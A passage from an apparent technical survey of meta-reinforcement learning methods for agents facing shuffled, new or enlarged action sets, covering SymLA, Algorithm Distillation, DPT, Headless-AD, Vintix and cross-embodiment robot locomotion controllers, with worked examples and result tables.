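where F and G are learnt functions that are also the same everywhere. The forward message m_b collects what all the readings imply about action b, and one of its entries serves as the action's score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The backward message nₐ carries information from the actions back to the inputs, as error signals do in ordinary neural-network training. SymLA has to learn a use for it. The program runs the update twice per step so that information can travel both ways before the agent acts.

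None of these formulas depends on the numbers a and b, and the sums do not depend on order. Swapping two buttons before a lifetime begins has the same effect as swapping two columns of small networks, whose initial hidden states are all drawn from the same random distribution. SymLA is therefore permutation invariant, and in the biased bandit it cannot initially prefer the first arm, because nothing distinguishes that arm's column until the agent has pulled it. To add an action, the program adds a column of small networks, which needs no new weights.

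Agents that score actions by their features are also permutation invariant, but they have information about each action before using it. SymLA has to learn what each action does in every lifetime, even if the actions never change. It is also invariant only to swaps made before a lifetime starts. If actions are swapped partway through, its hidden states still hold what it learnt about the old actions, and it has to overwrite them.

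Kirsch and colleagues trained the weights θ with evolution strategies, which tries many slightly altered copies of θ and moves θ towards the copies that earn the most reward. Outside the bandit tasks, they ran 20,000 rounds, each with 512 copies and 10 lifetimes of 500 steps per copy, or about 51 billion steps in all.

### Shuffled controls and extra arms

The main comparison used three standard control tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Acrobot it swings up a two-part arm, and in MountainCar it drives a weak car out of a valley. Kirsch and colleagues trained SymLA and an ordinary recurrent agent on each task with the sensor readings and actions in their usual order, and the two did about equally well. When the researchers shuffled the readings and actions, SymLA still did well, learning the new order within its 500-step lifetime, while the ordinary agent failed.

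This shows that the symmetry works as intended, but it is limited evidence about unseen actions. The researchers shuffled the readings and actions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the ordinary agent's failure came from the actions. The actions were also just the training actions with different numbers, and each task has only two or three.

A bandit experiment tested agents on new numbers of actions. Each arm's payout probability was random, and an agent had 100 pulls. The table gives the average regret, so lower numbers are better. The last row, calculated from the distribution of payouts, is the regret of an agent that chooses at random.

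| Arms in training | Tested with 2 | Tested with 8 | Tested with 10 | Tested with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Random choice | 17 | 39 | 41 | 42 |

An agent trained with eight arms did as well on 12 arms as one trained with 12. But the agent trained with 12 arms did no better than random choice on two, perhaps because it had learnt a way of exploring that suits many arms. Training with only two arms also transferred badly to more arms, which Kirsch and colleagues attribute to the agent learning a solution that works only for two. The ordinary recurrent agent could not be tested this way because it has a fixed number of outputs.

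Two further experiments changed the rewards or the task itself. In a grid world, hearts gave a reward of 1 and traps a reward of −1 during training. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the ordinary agent kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA learnt to collect the traps. With the original rewards, the ordinary agent went straight for the hearts, but SymLA earned almost nothing at first because it had to learn which object gave which reward. SymLA also learnt to balance a pole after training only in a grid world, but the ordinary agent did not.

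### Scrambling the controls during training

Another way to prevent the bias is to keep an ordinary network and change its training. If the better arm is the first one in half of the training lifetimes and the second in the other half, the agent has to watch the rewards. Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for continuous controls. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a random matrix M, and the environment carries out

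a′ = M a

instead of the agent's output a. Suppose the real controls are steering and throttle, and M turns the output (1, 0) into (−0.6, 0.8). Raising the agent's first output then steers left and opens the throttle. Because the mixing is linear, two well-chosen tries would in principle reveal all of M, if the agent could see their effects clearly. Lu and colleagues made this harder by mixing the observations with another random matrix.

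On a pole-balancing task with 16 tries per lifetime, the agents improved from one try to the next. Lu and colleagues then allowed 32 tries. An agent built on S5, a recurrent design for long sequences, still did well, but one with an older kind of recurrent network seemed to have overfitted to the 16 tries it had in training.

They also trained an S5 agent on six simulated control tasks, using two billion frames, and tested it on five others without changing its weights. It transferred well to some of them but failed at swinging up a pendulum, a task whose observations, actions and rewards were all new to it. Where it succeeded, its controls were new mixtures of the kind it had practised with. Scrambled training can therefore prepare an agent for controls like those in the scrambled set, but it does not guarantee transfer to other kinds. Shuffling actions did not help another system, Algorithm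 Distillation.

In *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025) changed how the program draws the random matrices, building each one as a product of matrices from a small set. This improved the best average score on held-out tasks in all five games they tried, though the score was still negative in three. They changed only the matrices for observations, and the test used one fixed mapping for each held-out game, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar controls.

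Grigsby and colleagues also use hidden scrambling, but they scramble observations rather than actions. In their ColorGrid task, the agent moves around a grid to find the cell with the highest reward, and a hidden permutation changes which cell it appears to be in. A command to move right always moves the agent right on the true grid, but the agent may appear to land anywhere on the grid, so the task is easy to mistake for one with scrambled controls.

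Another of their tasks, Wind, does change what commands do. A hidden wind shifts the agent at every step, so that

new position = old position + command + wind.

An agent can learn the wind in one step by giving a command of zero. The training and test winds came from the same range, and the harder test changed the location of the goal, so this task does not show how an agent would handle an unfamiliar kind of control either.

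### What the agents know about their controls

Good performance does not show whether an agent has worked out what each control does, so Velazquez-Vargas, Christian and colleagues (2024) looked inside recurrent agents in *Learning to Abstract Visuomotor Mappings using Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The agents used three keys to move a cursor up-left, down-left or right on a 9 × 9 grid. Which key produced which direction depended on one of two mappings, and the mapping in force changed at random between rounds. One agent received a cue that identified the mapping, and another did not.

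The agent with the cue did better, as did people with a similar cue in an experiment with 32 participants. The researchers then compared each agent's hidden states under the two mappings. The states stayed highly correlated throughout a round in the agent without the cue, but the correlation fell to about zero by the sixth step in the agent with it. The agent with the cue apparently represented the two mappings separately, while the other used much the same representation for both.

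In principle, the agent without the cue could have identified the mapping from a single key press, since each key moved the cursor in a different direction under each mapping. But the paper lists only the positions of the cursor and target as that agent's inputs, whereas RL² also receives its last action. Without that input, a network cannot easily learn what each key does, so the experiment probably underestimates what memory can achieve. Both mappings also appeared in training, so the agents did not have to work out a new one.

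*Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that RL²'s hidden states only weakly separate different kinds of task. It attributes this to RL² lacking an explicit representation of the task, which the paper's own method has.

Some evidence suggests that agents can learn how actions relate to one another. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer to choose actions in branching mazes after reading a record of another agent's random exploration. The actions were to stay, go back to the previous junction, or take one of two branches. In some tests, the agent started from a place that the record reached only after the last reward. Standard Q-learning did poorly from there because it passes a reward's value back only to places visited before the reward. The transformer did better. Fang and Rajan suggest that it had learnt to infer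 inverse actions, meaning that if a branch leads from A to B, going back leads from B to A.

Such knowledge would help with new controls, since learning what one button does would also reveal what its opposite does. But Fang and Rajan inferred this ability from the agent's choices, and the agent's four actions kept the same meanings throughout. The agent may only have learnt during training that one particular command undoes two others.

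### How many tries it takes

An agent can identify n buttons in n − 1 tries if it knows that they have n different effects, one each, and it sees every effect clearly. For the 18 joystick commands of the Atari console, that is 17 tries. If a button has an effect the agent has never met, the agent must try it at least once, and often more, because the effect may depend on the situation. In Breakout, the command that serves the ball does nothing while a ball is in play, so an agent that tries it then may conclude that it is useless. Random rewards also increase the number of tries needed. With 12 arms, SymLA lost 17 points of reward in 100 pulls, partly from trying poor arms. In a physical system, some of these first tries could do damage.

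The agent also needs a signal to learn from. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's input, the network performed at chance on every bandit task. In a task with observations, an agent can see that a button moves the cursor even if this earns no reward. But if a button slowly drains a battery, and neither the observations nor the reward reflect this, the agent cannot discover it by trying the button.

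If the controls change during a lifetime, the agent has to detect that its evidence is out of date. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on two-armed bandits whose odds changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The agent gave more weight to recent rewards when the odds changed quickly, and it lost less reward than standard methods. However, its training included such changes, and training gives an agent no incentive to learn this if the controls never change within a lifetime.

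The tasks in all these experiments are small, and SymLA in its present form would take a lot of computation to scale up. A grey image of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 values, so with 18 actions the agent would need 127,008 small networks. Kirsch and colleagues say the design can be adapted to convolutional networks, the usual kind for processing images, but they did not test this. Full permutation invariance would also be a drawback for images, because an agent that treats every ordering of the pixels alike has to learn in each lifetime which pixels are next to each other.

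## Transformers that learn new action sets from their own history

A single transformer can read thousands of past steps, whereas SymLA needs a small network for every pairing of a sensor reading with an action. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to learn new tasks by having it imitate other agents while they were still learning.

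### Imitating agents that are still learning

Algorithm Distillation has two stages. First, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks, and the program saves everything the agent observed, did and earned, from its first random attempts to its last good ones. Then a transformer reads long stretches of these learning histories and learns to predict the next action. Its loss is

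L(θ) = −Σ ln P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where oₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ is the history before it, and the sum runs over all steps of all histories. A language model learns to predict the next word with the same kind of loss.

Suppose one of the agents went left in its 40th episode, found nothing, and went right more often in its 41st. To predict the 41st episode well, the transformer must infer from the 40th what the agent will change. In a new task, the transformer's own actions and rewards become the history. It predicts what a learner would do next, the program takes that action, and performance improves even though the weights stay fixed.

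This works only if the transformer's context covers more than one episode, because a single episode rarely shows any improvement. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of learning when the context was about as long as an episode, but near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. A transformer trained only on expert play, with no record of how the experts learned, mostly failed to improve.

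One of the tasks, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent sees its coordinates and can move in four directions or stay put. A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on histories from fewer than 2,000 of them and did almost as well as possible on the rest. In both versions it matched the final performance that RL², the recurrent agent described earlier, reached after a billion steps of training. It also learnt from less experience than the algorithm it imitated. That algorithm pooled the experience of 100 copies of an agent, but each saved history followed a single copy, so the transformer saw agents that seemed to improve very quickly on their own.

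In a bandit with ten arms, the good arms were usually the odd-numbered ones in training and the even-numbered ones in the test. A transformer trained with Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the standard algorithm that had produced its training histories, while RL² handled the switch less well. Algorithm Distillation can evidently overcome some expectations about which action is best, but it has trouble when the actions themselves change.

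### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the transformer predicts. Their Decision Pretrained Transformer (DPT) reads a state s and a set D of recorded moves from the same task, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. It then predicts a*, the best action in state s. The loss is

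−Σ ln M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ contains the first j moves. Someone has to supply the best actions during training, although the choices of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning worked almost as well.

The agent explores even though this loss has no term for exploration. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor. With no recorded moves, the best prediction is 50% left and 50% right, so an agent that samples from the prediction tries one end at random. Once the record includes a visit to the empty left end, the prediction shifts to the right. Lee and colleagues proved that this amounts to posterior sampling if the training procedure is slightly modified and the network fits its training data perfectly. In posterior sampling, a classical method, the agent draws a task at random from those that fit the evidence and acts as if it were the real one.

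The proof also gives a bound on regret. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret grows no faster than about

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the largest factor by which any task is more likely in the test than in training. If a test task could not have occurred in training at all, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A task that depends on a truly new action falls into that category.

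DPT did well on new goals. In a 10 × 10 Dark Room with 20 held-out goals, it received records of random wandering that had earned an average reward of 1.1. DPT averaged 61.5, often by walking straight to the goal once the records showed where it was.

### Shuffled and replaced actions

Sinii and colleagues tested how Algorithm Distillation performs when the actions change. In their version of the dark grid, an action is a sequence of three moves, each up, down, left, right or stay, so there are 5³ = 125 actions. They picked 50 at random for training and held out the other 75. An episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent's path crosses the hidden goal.

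The transformer did well with the 50 training actions, including on new goals, but much worse when Sinii and colleagues shuffled them or swapped in 50 of the held-out ones. Training on shuffled sets did not help, so they concluded that the network has to be designed so that the order of actions does not affect it.

That claim is probably too general, because DPT has an ordinary output layer and Lee and colleagues found that it could adapt to 20 held-out orderings of Dark Room's five moves. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar task, in which the goal is always in the corner opposite the start, so the agent only has to find out what its commands do. Five moves have 120 orderings, and the paper uses 108 for training and 12 for testing. Fifty actions have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, so training can cover almost none of them. DPT is also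 trained to predict the best action, not the next action a learner took. Either difference could explain why shuffling worked in one case and failed in the other.

Shuffling cannot prepare either network for a sixth move, since both have one output per action.

### How Headless-AD represents actions

Headless-AD, Sinii and colleagues' alternative, replaces the action labels in the history with random vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. It draws a new set at each training step. The vector for "up, up, left" keeps changing, so the transformer cannot memorise it and has to learn from the history what happened after the agent used it.

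The transformer outputs a single vector, â, rather than a score for each action. This vector is the same size as the action vectors, and the program compares it with each of them. The transformer's input starts with a list of the vectors for all available actions, followed by the history. Without that list, the transformer would have no information about actions the agent has not yet used.

For training, Sinii and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which rewards the output for being close to the right vector and far from the others:

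L = −E[ ln ( exp(â · eₐ / τ) / Σ exp(â · e_b / τ) ) ].

Here eₐ is the embedding of the action that the learner in the history took next, the sum runs over all available actions b, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Contrastive losses are usually used to learn embeddings, but these embeddings are random and fixed, and training updates only the transformer.

#### One decision with three buttons

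Suppose an agent on a straight track has three buttons, and the program draws these vectors for them:

e_A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), e_B = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), e_C = (0, 0, 1).

In its first episode the agent pressed A, moved left and earned nothing. In its second it pressed B, moved right and reached the goal. It has never pressed C. The third episode begins at the same place, and the transformer reads the list of three vectors, the two earlier episodes and the current position. Say it outputs

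â = (−2.4, 1.8, 1).

The inner products with the three vectors are 0 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. A softmax turns these into probabilities of 4%, 84% and 11%. If the program samples from them, the agent will most likely press B again but may try C. The program can also take the action with the highest score. Sinii and colleagues treated the choice between these two methods as a setting to tune, and sampled in the grid world. If this were a training example with τ = 1, the loss would be 0.17 if the learner's next action was B and 2.17 if it was C.

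Because the action vectors are at right angles to each other, the transformer can set each action's score separately. If C's vector had an inner product of 0.8 with B's, raising B's score to 3 would by itself raise C's to 2.4. An n-dimensional space can hold only n vectors at right angles to each other, so the number of dimensions limits how many actions the agent can score separately.

Changing which action has which effect before the agent starts makes no difference to Headless-AD, because its action vectors carry no information about what the actions do. The order of the action list could in principle matter, since a transformer reads the list in sequence and might learn that the first entries tend to be good. A bandit experiment suggests that any such effect is weak. The odd-numbered arms were better in 95% of the training bandits, but Headless-AD did almost as well as a standard algorithm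 when the even-numbered arms were better.

### More arms and longer moves

Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on data from a standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, which is the bandit form of posterior sampling. They ran Thompson sampling for 300 pulls on each of 10,000 bandits with 4 to 20 arms, then tested the trained agent on bandits with up to 50 arms. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is Thompson sampling, the agent scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. It matched or beat versions of Algorithm Distillation that they had trained separately for each number of arms.

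A new arm is a weak test of unseen actions because every arm has the same two possible outcomes, a reward or no reward. The experiment shows that the agent can handle a longer list of actions. Results were similar on a second bandit, in which the reward also depended on a changing state, and Headless-AD performed about as well as LinUCB there.

The grid world is more informative because its actions have different effects. Headless-AD trained on 50 actions and did about equally well when the researchers shuffled them, replaced them with unseen ones, or enlarged the set to the 75 unseen actions or to all 125. Averaged over these sets, it reached the goal in 87% of episodes. On the larger sets, it beat versions of Algorithm Distillation retrained for those sets. Sinii and colleagues say Algorithm Distillation is very sensitive to its settings, so careful tuning might close some of that gap.

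Many of the unseen actions nearly duplicated training actions. "Up, up, left" and "up, left, up" end in the same cell, and away from the walls the 125 actions lead to only 25 cells. With a random split, the training actions reach most of those cells. Sinii and colleagues therefore tried another split, where training actions moved the agent by zero, one or three cells and test actions moved it by two. Success on the test actions fell slightly but stayed well above chance and above Algorithm Distillation.

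This is the best evidence that Headless-AD can learn what an unfamiliar action does, but it covers only short walks on a familiar grid. The experiments do not show whether the agent could understand an action whose consequences are unlike anything in the training histories, such as opening a door or breaking the robot.

### Which parts matter

Sinii and colleagues removed the main components one at a time. In the table, the bandit scores are scaled so that Thompson sampling gets 1, and the last column gives the grid-world success rate averaged over all five action sets.

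| Version | Bandit, 20 arms | Bandit, 50 arms | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Headless-AD | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| No list of available actions | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Random vectors not at right angles | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Squared error instead of the contrastive loss | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The list of actions and the right angles matter most when there are many arms and little time. In the grid world, the agent has 1,000 episodes and eventually encounters most actions, so removing the list has little effect on its performance.

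Training with squared error pushes the transformer to reproduce the next action's vector exactly. When a learner might take any of several actions, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of their vectors, which doesn't identify any one of them. That may be why this version explored badly. In the bandits it tried only 2.4 arms on average and kept pulling those. In the grid world it tried every action in every set but still did no better than chance.

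### Every action starts as a blank

The random vectors that make Headless-AD flexible contain no information about what the actions do. Before the agent has used button C, it cannot tell from e_C what C does, and it has no reason to prefer one untried button to another, even if one rings a bell and the other starts a fire. Jain and colleagues' agents use embeddings computed from recordings, so they could tell the two buttons apart in advance if the recordings showed the difference.

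The program draws new action vectors for each deployment, so the agent does not recognise even the 50 actions it trained with and has to try them again. It can also forget what it has tried. In the grid world, its memory holds at most 100 steps, fewer than the 125 actions in the largest set. Once an action's bad result has dropped out of memory, the history may contain little to distinguish that action from one the agent has never used.

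Headless-AD tried most of the actions available to it in the grid world, using about 57 from sets that averaged 70. Sinii and colleagues encouraged this when they tuned the network by choosing the settings that maximised the sum of the final return and the share of available actions the agent tried. This is a sensible way to encourage exploration in a grid where no action does any damage, but it could be dangerous elsewhere. Sinii and colleagues warn that the agent may carry out harmful actions before it learns that they are harmful.

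An agent can have flexible outputs and still start with information about its actions. *Dyad* (2026), a design for language-model agents, also represents each candidate action as a vector, but a separate network computes that vector from a written description of the action. A button labelled "start fire" would have an informative vector from the beginning, provided the label was accurate.

Headless-AD also assumes that the action set stays the same throughout a deployment. The designers of the exploring robot in *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* had planned to use Headless-AD but ruled it out for this reason.

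### Unseen tasks and unseen action sets

Papers on in-context reinforcement learning often report success on "unseen" tasks, but in most of them only the goal is new. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), for example, trains on 80 of the 100 possible goals in Dark Room and tests on the other 20, with the same five moves throughout. Much of the theory also assumes that all environments share one set of actions, including *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which analyses both Algorithm Distillation and DPT.

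In a Markov decision process, an unseen task has a new reward function R or new transition probabilities T, while an unseen action set has a new A. Shuffled controls can be described either way. If command 2 used to move the agent right and now moves it left, either the actions have changed places or the environment responds differently to command 2. Lee and colleagues classify their shuffled Dark Room as having new dynamics. Adding a sixth command can only be described as a new action set, because T had no entry for that command before.

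The distinction matters most for the largest models. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, applied Algorithm Distillation to 87 tasks from four domains, including simulated walkers, a robot arm and a pair of robot hands. Saving the full learning history of an agent for every task would have been expensive, so they imitated one. They took a trained agent and mixed its actions with random noise,

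a = (1 − ε) · (trained agent's action) + ε · (random action),

and lowered ε from 1 to 0 over the course of the recording. The resulting data look like an agent that starts out clumsy and gradually improves.

Vintix improved over successive episodes on its training tasks and came close to the performance of the trained agents it had imitated. It also coped with changes in gravity and viscosity, but Polubarov and colleagues found that it was "not yet capable" of handling significantly new tasks.

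*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin et al., 2026) switched to DPT and expanded the training data to 209 tasks from ten domains. The model has 928 million parameters, and its decoder uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them towards an action in small steps. This suits tasks with several good answers. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, flow matching can pick one side, whereas a decoder that averages the two will hit the obstacle.

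On 46 held-out tasks, the new model did much better than the first Vintix. Scores are scaled so that 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the level of the trained agent that supplied the demonstrations. With 2,500 steps of demonstrations in each case, the model scored 102% in driving, 100% in a collection of control problems, 92% in heating and cooling buildings, and 78% in managing buildings' energy use. Starting with no demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but did worse with the robot arm and the robot hands.

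All of these results involve action formats that were present in training. Tasks with the same observation and action format form a group with its own encoder and decoder, and the groups share only the transformer between them. The table shows what was new in the held-out tasks.

| Domain | What was new |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | Gravity and viscosity |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | Five jobs, such as locking a door |
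| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | Five jobs, such as handling a kettle |
| Industrial-Benchmark (simulated plant) | Higher values of one operating setting |
| Kinetix (two-dimensional physics) | Six scenes, including a walker and a lunar lander |
| CityLearn (energy in buildings) | Later months |
| HumEnv (humanoid body) | Three poses or movements |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather instead of hot or cool |
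| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts |
| ControlGym (control problems) | Three systems, chosen with a preference for familiar formats |

One of the robot-hand tasks, passing an object from one hand to the other, had a format that no training task shared. The model had no encoder or decoder for that format, so it could not run on the task. Polubarov and colleagues assigned it a score of 0, the level of random behaviour.

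Among the tasks that did run, the Kinetix scenes may come closest to testing unseen actions. The same output could drive a leg in one scene and fire a thruster in another, so an action in a familiar format may have unfamiliar effects. The model passed 75% of the demonstrators' level in four domains, but Kinetix was not one of them.

### One output for every format

Polubarov and colleagues say that building a model that does not depend on the number of its inputs and outputs is an open problem. Headless-AD solves this problem for discrete actions, but its random vectors cannot be applied directly to a robot whose action is a set of continuous motor commands.

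Lu and colleagues, whose scrambled controls the previous section described, proposed a partial solution in 2023. In their experiments across several simulated bodies, the agent always output two numbers, and a random matrix converted them into as many motor commands as the body needed. This let the same network control any body. But two numbers can produce only a two-dimensional slice of the possible commands, so an agent with six motors could never set all six independently.

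The byte-generating agent of Hou and colleagues has no such restriction. Besides the grid task that accepts pairs of numbers, the same design learnt one task that accepts whole-number commands and one that accepts a single force. With fixed weights, it succeeded in 36 of 60 test episodes on the whole-number task and 29 of 60 on the force task. But Hou and colleagues trained a new agent for each task, and they leave open whether an agent trained on one format could learn another from its history.

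*ICR-RL* (2025) uses TabPFN, a transformer trained to predict numbers from tables of examples, and turns reinforcement learning into that kind of prediction problem. The method works with both discrete and continuous actions. It needs no training on reinforcement-learning tasks, so the model has never learnt any action set. Much as with Headless-AD, it can learn about a new action only from examples collected in the task.

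Language models avoid the format problem by writing their actions as text, so a new command needs no new output. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) studies such agents in tasks that last several episodes. The agent keeps the whole transcript, and the environment's rules don't change between episodes, so what it learns about a command early on remains valid later.

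*One for All* (He, Dong et al., 2026) proves that a transformer with fixed weights can estimate state values in different domains, as long as those values belong to a common family of functions. Each layer applies one step of a standard learning rule to the input history. The proof takes the policy as given, so the transformer's input contains only states and rewards, not actions. The transformer can estimate how well a robot is doing under its current policy, but the theorem does not cover choosing among the robot's commands.

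## New motors, joints and robot bodies

A robot's controls are usually continuous. At each moment the agent outputs one number per motor, so an action for a four-legged robot with 12 motors is 12 numbers. An unseen action set then means a new body, with different joints, stronger or weaker motors, or more or fewer limbs.

Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *One Policy to Run Them All*, have the agent set a target angle for each joint:

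target angle = resting angle + σ · a

Here a is the agent's output and σ is a scale that engineers choose for each robot. A simple feedback controller then pulls the joint towards the target, with a strength that also varies between robots. On the A1, a robot dog made by Unitree, an output of 1 shifts the target by 0.25 radians, or about 14°. On the H1, a humanoid from the same company, the same output shifts the target by about 43°. The agent controls 12 joints on the A1 and 19 on the H1, so the actions for the two robots differ in length and in the effect of each number.

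One way to train a single network on both robots is to give it a fixed list of outputs and leave some idle on the smaller robot. The tenth output may then drive a hip on one robot and an elbow on another. Vintix II avoids this by giving each kind of body its own outputs, but a new kind of body has no outputs until someone trains them. When Bohlinger and colleagues trained on 16 robots at once, the network with idle outputs did noticeably worse than one with separate outputs.

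### One controller for every joint

A network can avoid both problems if it takes a description of each joint as input, as Jain and colleagues' agents do with an embedding of each tool. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) covers several versions of this idea. Shared Modular Policies (2020) puts a copy of the same small network at every motor, and neighbouring copies coordinate. MetaMorph (2022) gives a transformer one input token for each body part, and the transformer transferred to unseen computer-generated bodies with little or no extra training.

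Bohlinger and colleagues' own design is the unified robot morphology architecture (URMA). Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, simplified it to the following steps:

1. Each joint j has a fixed description dⱼ, which includes its axis of rotation and the strength of its motor, and a changing observation oⱼ, which includes its angle and speed.
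2. One network turns the description into a list of weights, αⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. Another turns the observation into a vector f(oⱼ) of the same length.
3. The program multiplies αⱼ and f(oⱼ) entry by entry and adds up the results for all joints. The sum has the same length however many joints there are.
4. The main network reads this sum, along with general information such as the tilt of the trunk, and outputs a vector u.
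5. The command for joint j is the inner product u · αⱼ.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with weights of (0.9, 0.1) for a knee and (0.1, 0.9) for a hip. If u is (0.5, −0.2), the knee's command is 0.43 and the hip's is −0.13. A spine joint absent from training might get the weights (0.5, 0.5), and its command would be 0.15, without anyone having to add an output for it. Whether 0.15 is a sensible command depends on how well the network has learnt to relate descriptions to movements, as with the features of a new tool.

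#### A robot dog with a flexible spine

Bohlinger and colleagues trained URMA on 15 robots and first tested it on an unseen robot, the A1. URMA made the A1 walk well, but so did the network with separate outputs for each kind of body, because the training set contained similar robot dogs. The Silver Badger is a harder case because it has an extra joint in its spine. URMA controlled it better than the alternatives did, but achieved a good gait only after 20 million steps of training on that robot.

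A year later, Bohlinger and Peters trained the newer version on 49 robots and tested it on the Silver Badger with no further training. The Silver Badger walked very well both in simulation and in the real world, even when people pushed it and pulled its legs. The new version had a larger network and was trained on more robots. Bohlinger and Peters also varied each robot's size, mass, motor strength and other properties during training, producing up to 10 million variants, and the descriptions given to the network included every change. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

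Good walking does not show that the controller used the spine. If the controller kept the spine near its resting angle, the Silver Badger would move much like an ordinary robot dog.

Unseen humanoids were harder to control. The real Booster T1 walked forwards and sideways reliably but regularly fell when it turned or walked backwards. The controller was too unstable to try on a real H1 until Bohlinger and Peters included the H1 in training. They give no success rates for these tests.

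#### More bodies or more data

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) measured how the number of robot bodies used in training affects generalization to new ones. The researchers used a program to generate 1,012 humanoid, four-legged and six-legged robots, and held out about a fifth of them from training. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each remaining robot, then trained a version of URMA to imitate all the experts.

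The average reward on the held-out bodies rose from 18 to nearly 30 as the share of training bodies used rose from 5% to 100%. Recording more movements from the same 5% of bodies soon stopped helping, so the gain came mainly from the variety of bodies. Four-legged and six-legged robots needed only about 100 training bodies of their own kind to reach their best performance, while humanoids were still improving when all the training bodies were used.

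The controller trained on all 817 training robots also worked on a real H1 and a real Go2, another robot dog, although it did less well on the H1. It needed only each robot's standard description file and current sensor readings. The experts had trained only on flat ground, but the Go2 also walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones. When the researchers restricted the movement of one knee, the Go2 walked with a stable limp.

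#### What a description can and cannot do

Making a robot's leg slightly longer changes the forces on it only slightly, but may call for a completely different gait. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) therefore uses a description of the robot's body to predict how it will move, and trains the controller on those predictions. An ordinary controller given the same description did equally well on the training robots, but its performance collapsed on unseen robots. The new method stayed close to the performance of controllers trained specifically for those robots. This supports the argument for predicting movement, but only for four-legged robots with three-part legs and accurate descriptions.

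Not every controller that takes descriptions as input can accept extra joints. In *PolyMorph*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for robots with two, three or four legs. Their transformer lets each joint exchange information only with the parts of the body connected to it. However, the network has separate output weights for each position in the list of joints, and the list has room for 15, so there are no output weights for a sixteenth joint.

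*PolyMorph* removes some of the manual work that a new robot usually requires. Bohlinger and Peters have to specify each robot's resting angles and the strength of its feedback controller, whereas Oh and colleagues calculate that strength from the masses in the robot's description file. For the Go1, a robot dog, their formula gives 25, compared with 30 from manual tuning.

Oh and colleagues also found that penalties for effort can distort training on many bodies, because a robot with more joints accumulates more penalties. Dividing the penalties by the number of joints or legs raised the average return from 1.1 to 5.0. They reported successful transfer to unseen bodies in simulation, but the two real robots they tested, Raibo1 and Raibo2, were both in the training set.

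*RecMorph* (2026) passes information along the structure of the body instead of using attention. In its tests, it transferred better than the other controllers to simulated bodies with unseen arrangements of limbs.

### Getting to know a body by moving it

A robot's description file does not show that a motor has burnt out or a leg has broken. An agent can detect such changes if it remembers what it told each joint to do and what happened next. Earlier meta-reinforcement learning methods used recent experience to adapt controllers built for a single robot to changes in how that robot moved. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended this to many bodies and a much longer memory.

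LocoFormer is a transformer trained on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The agent gets no description of its body. In training, it practises for a random length of time, during which it may fall and start again, and then makes a final attempt. As in RL², its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. With its six layers, LocoFormer can draw on the last 896 steps, or about 18 seconds, whereas most walking controllers have a memory of a few hundred milliseconds.

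For the main test, Liu and colleagues simulated ten existing robots that were not in the training set. They measured how far each robot moved towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over 1,000 environments per robot, with rough ground.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
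| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Transformer with a body description and short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network trained the same way | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Controller trained on the robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of the ten robots have features that the generator could not produce, such as the hip angles of the Berkeley Humanoid, so the agent was doing more than recognising familiar designs. The comparison with the controller that was given a body description is less informative, because that controller had access to only its last 64 steps, a little over a second. It did about as well as LocoFormer on the three robot dogs. Liu and colleagues did not report a version with both a description and a long memory.

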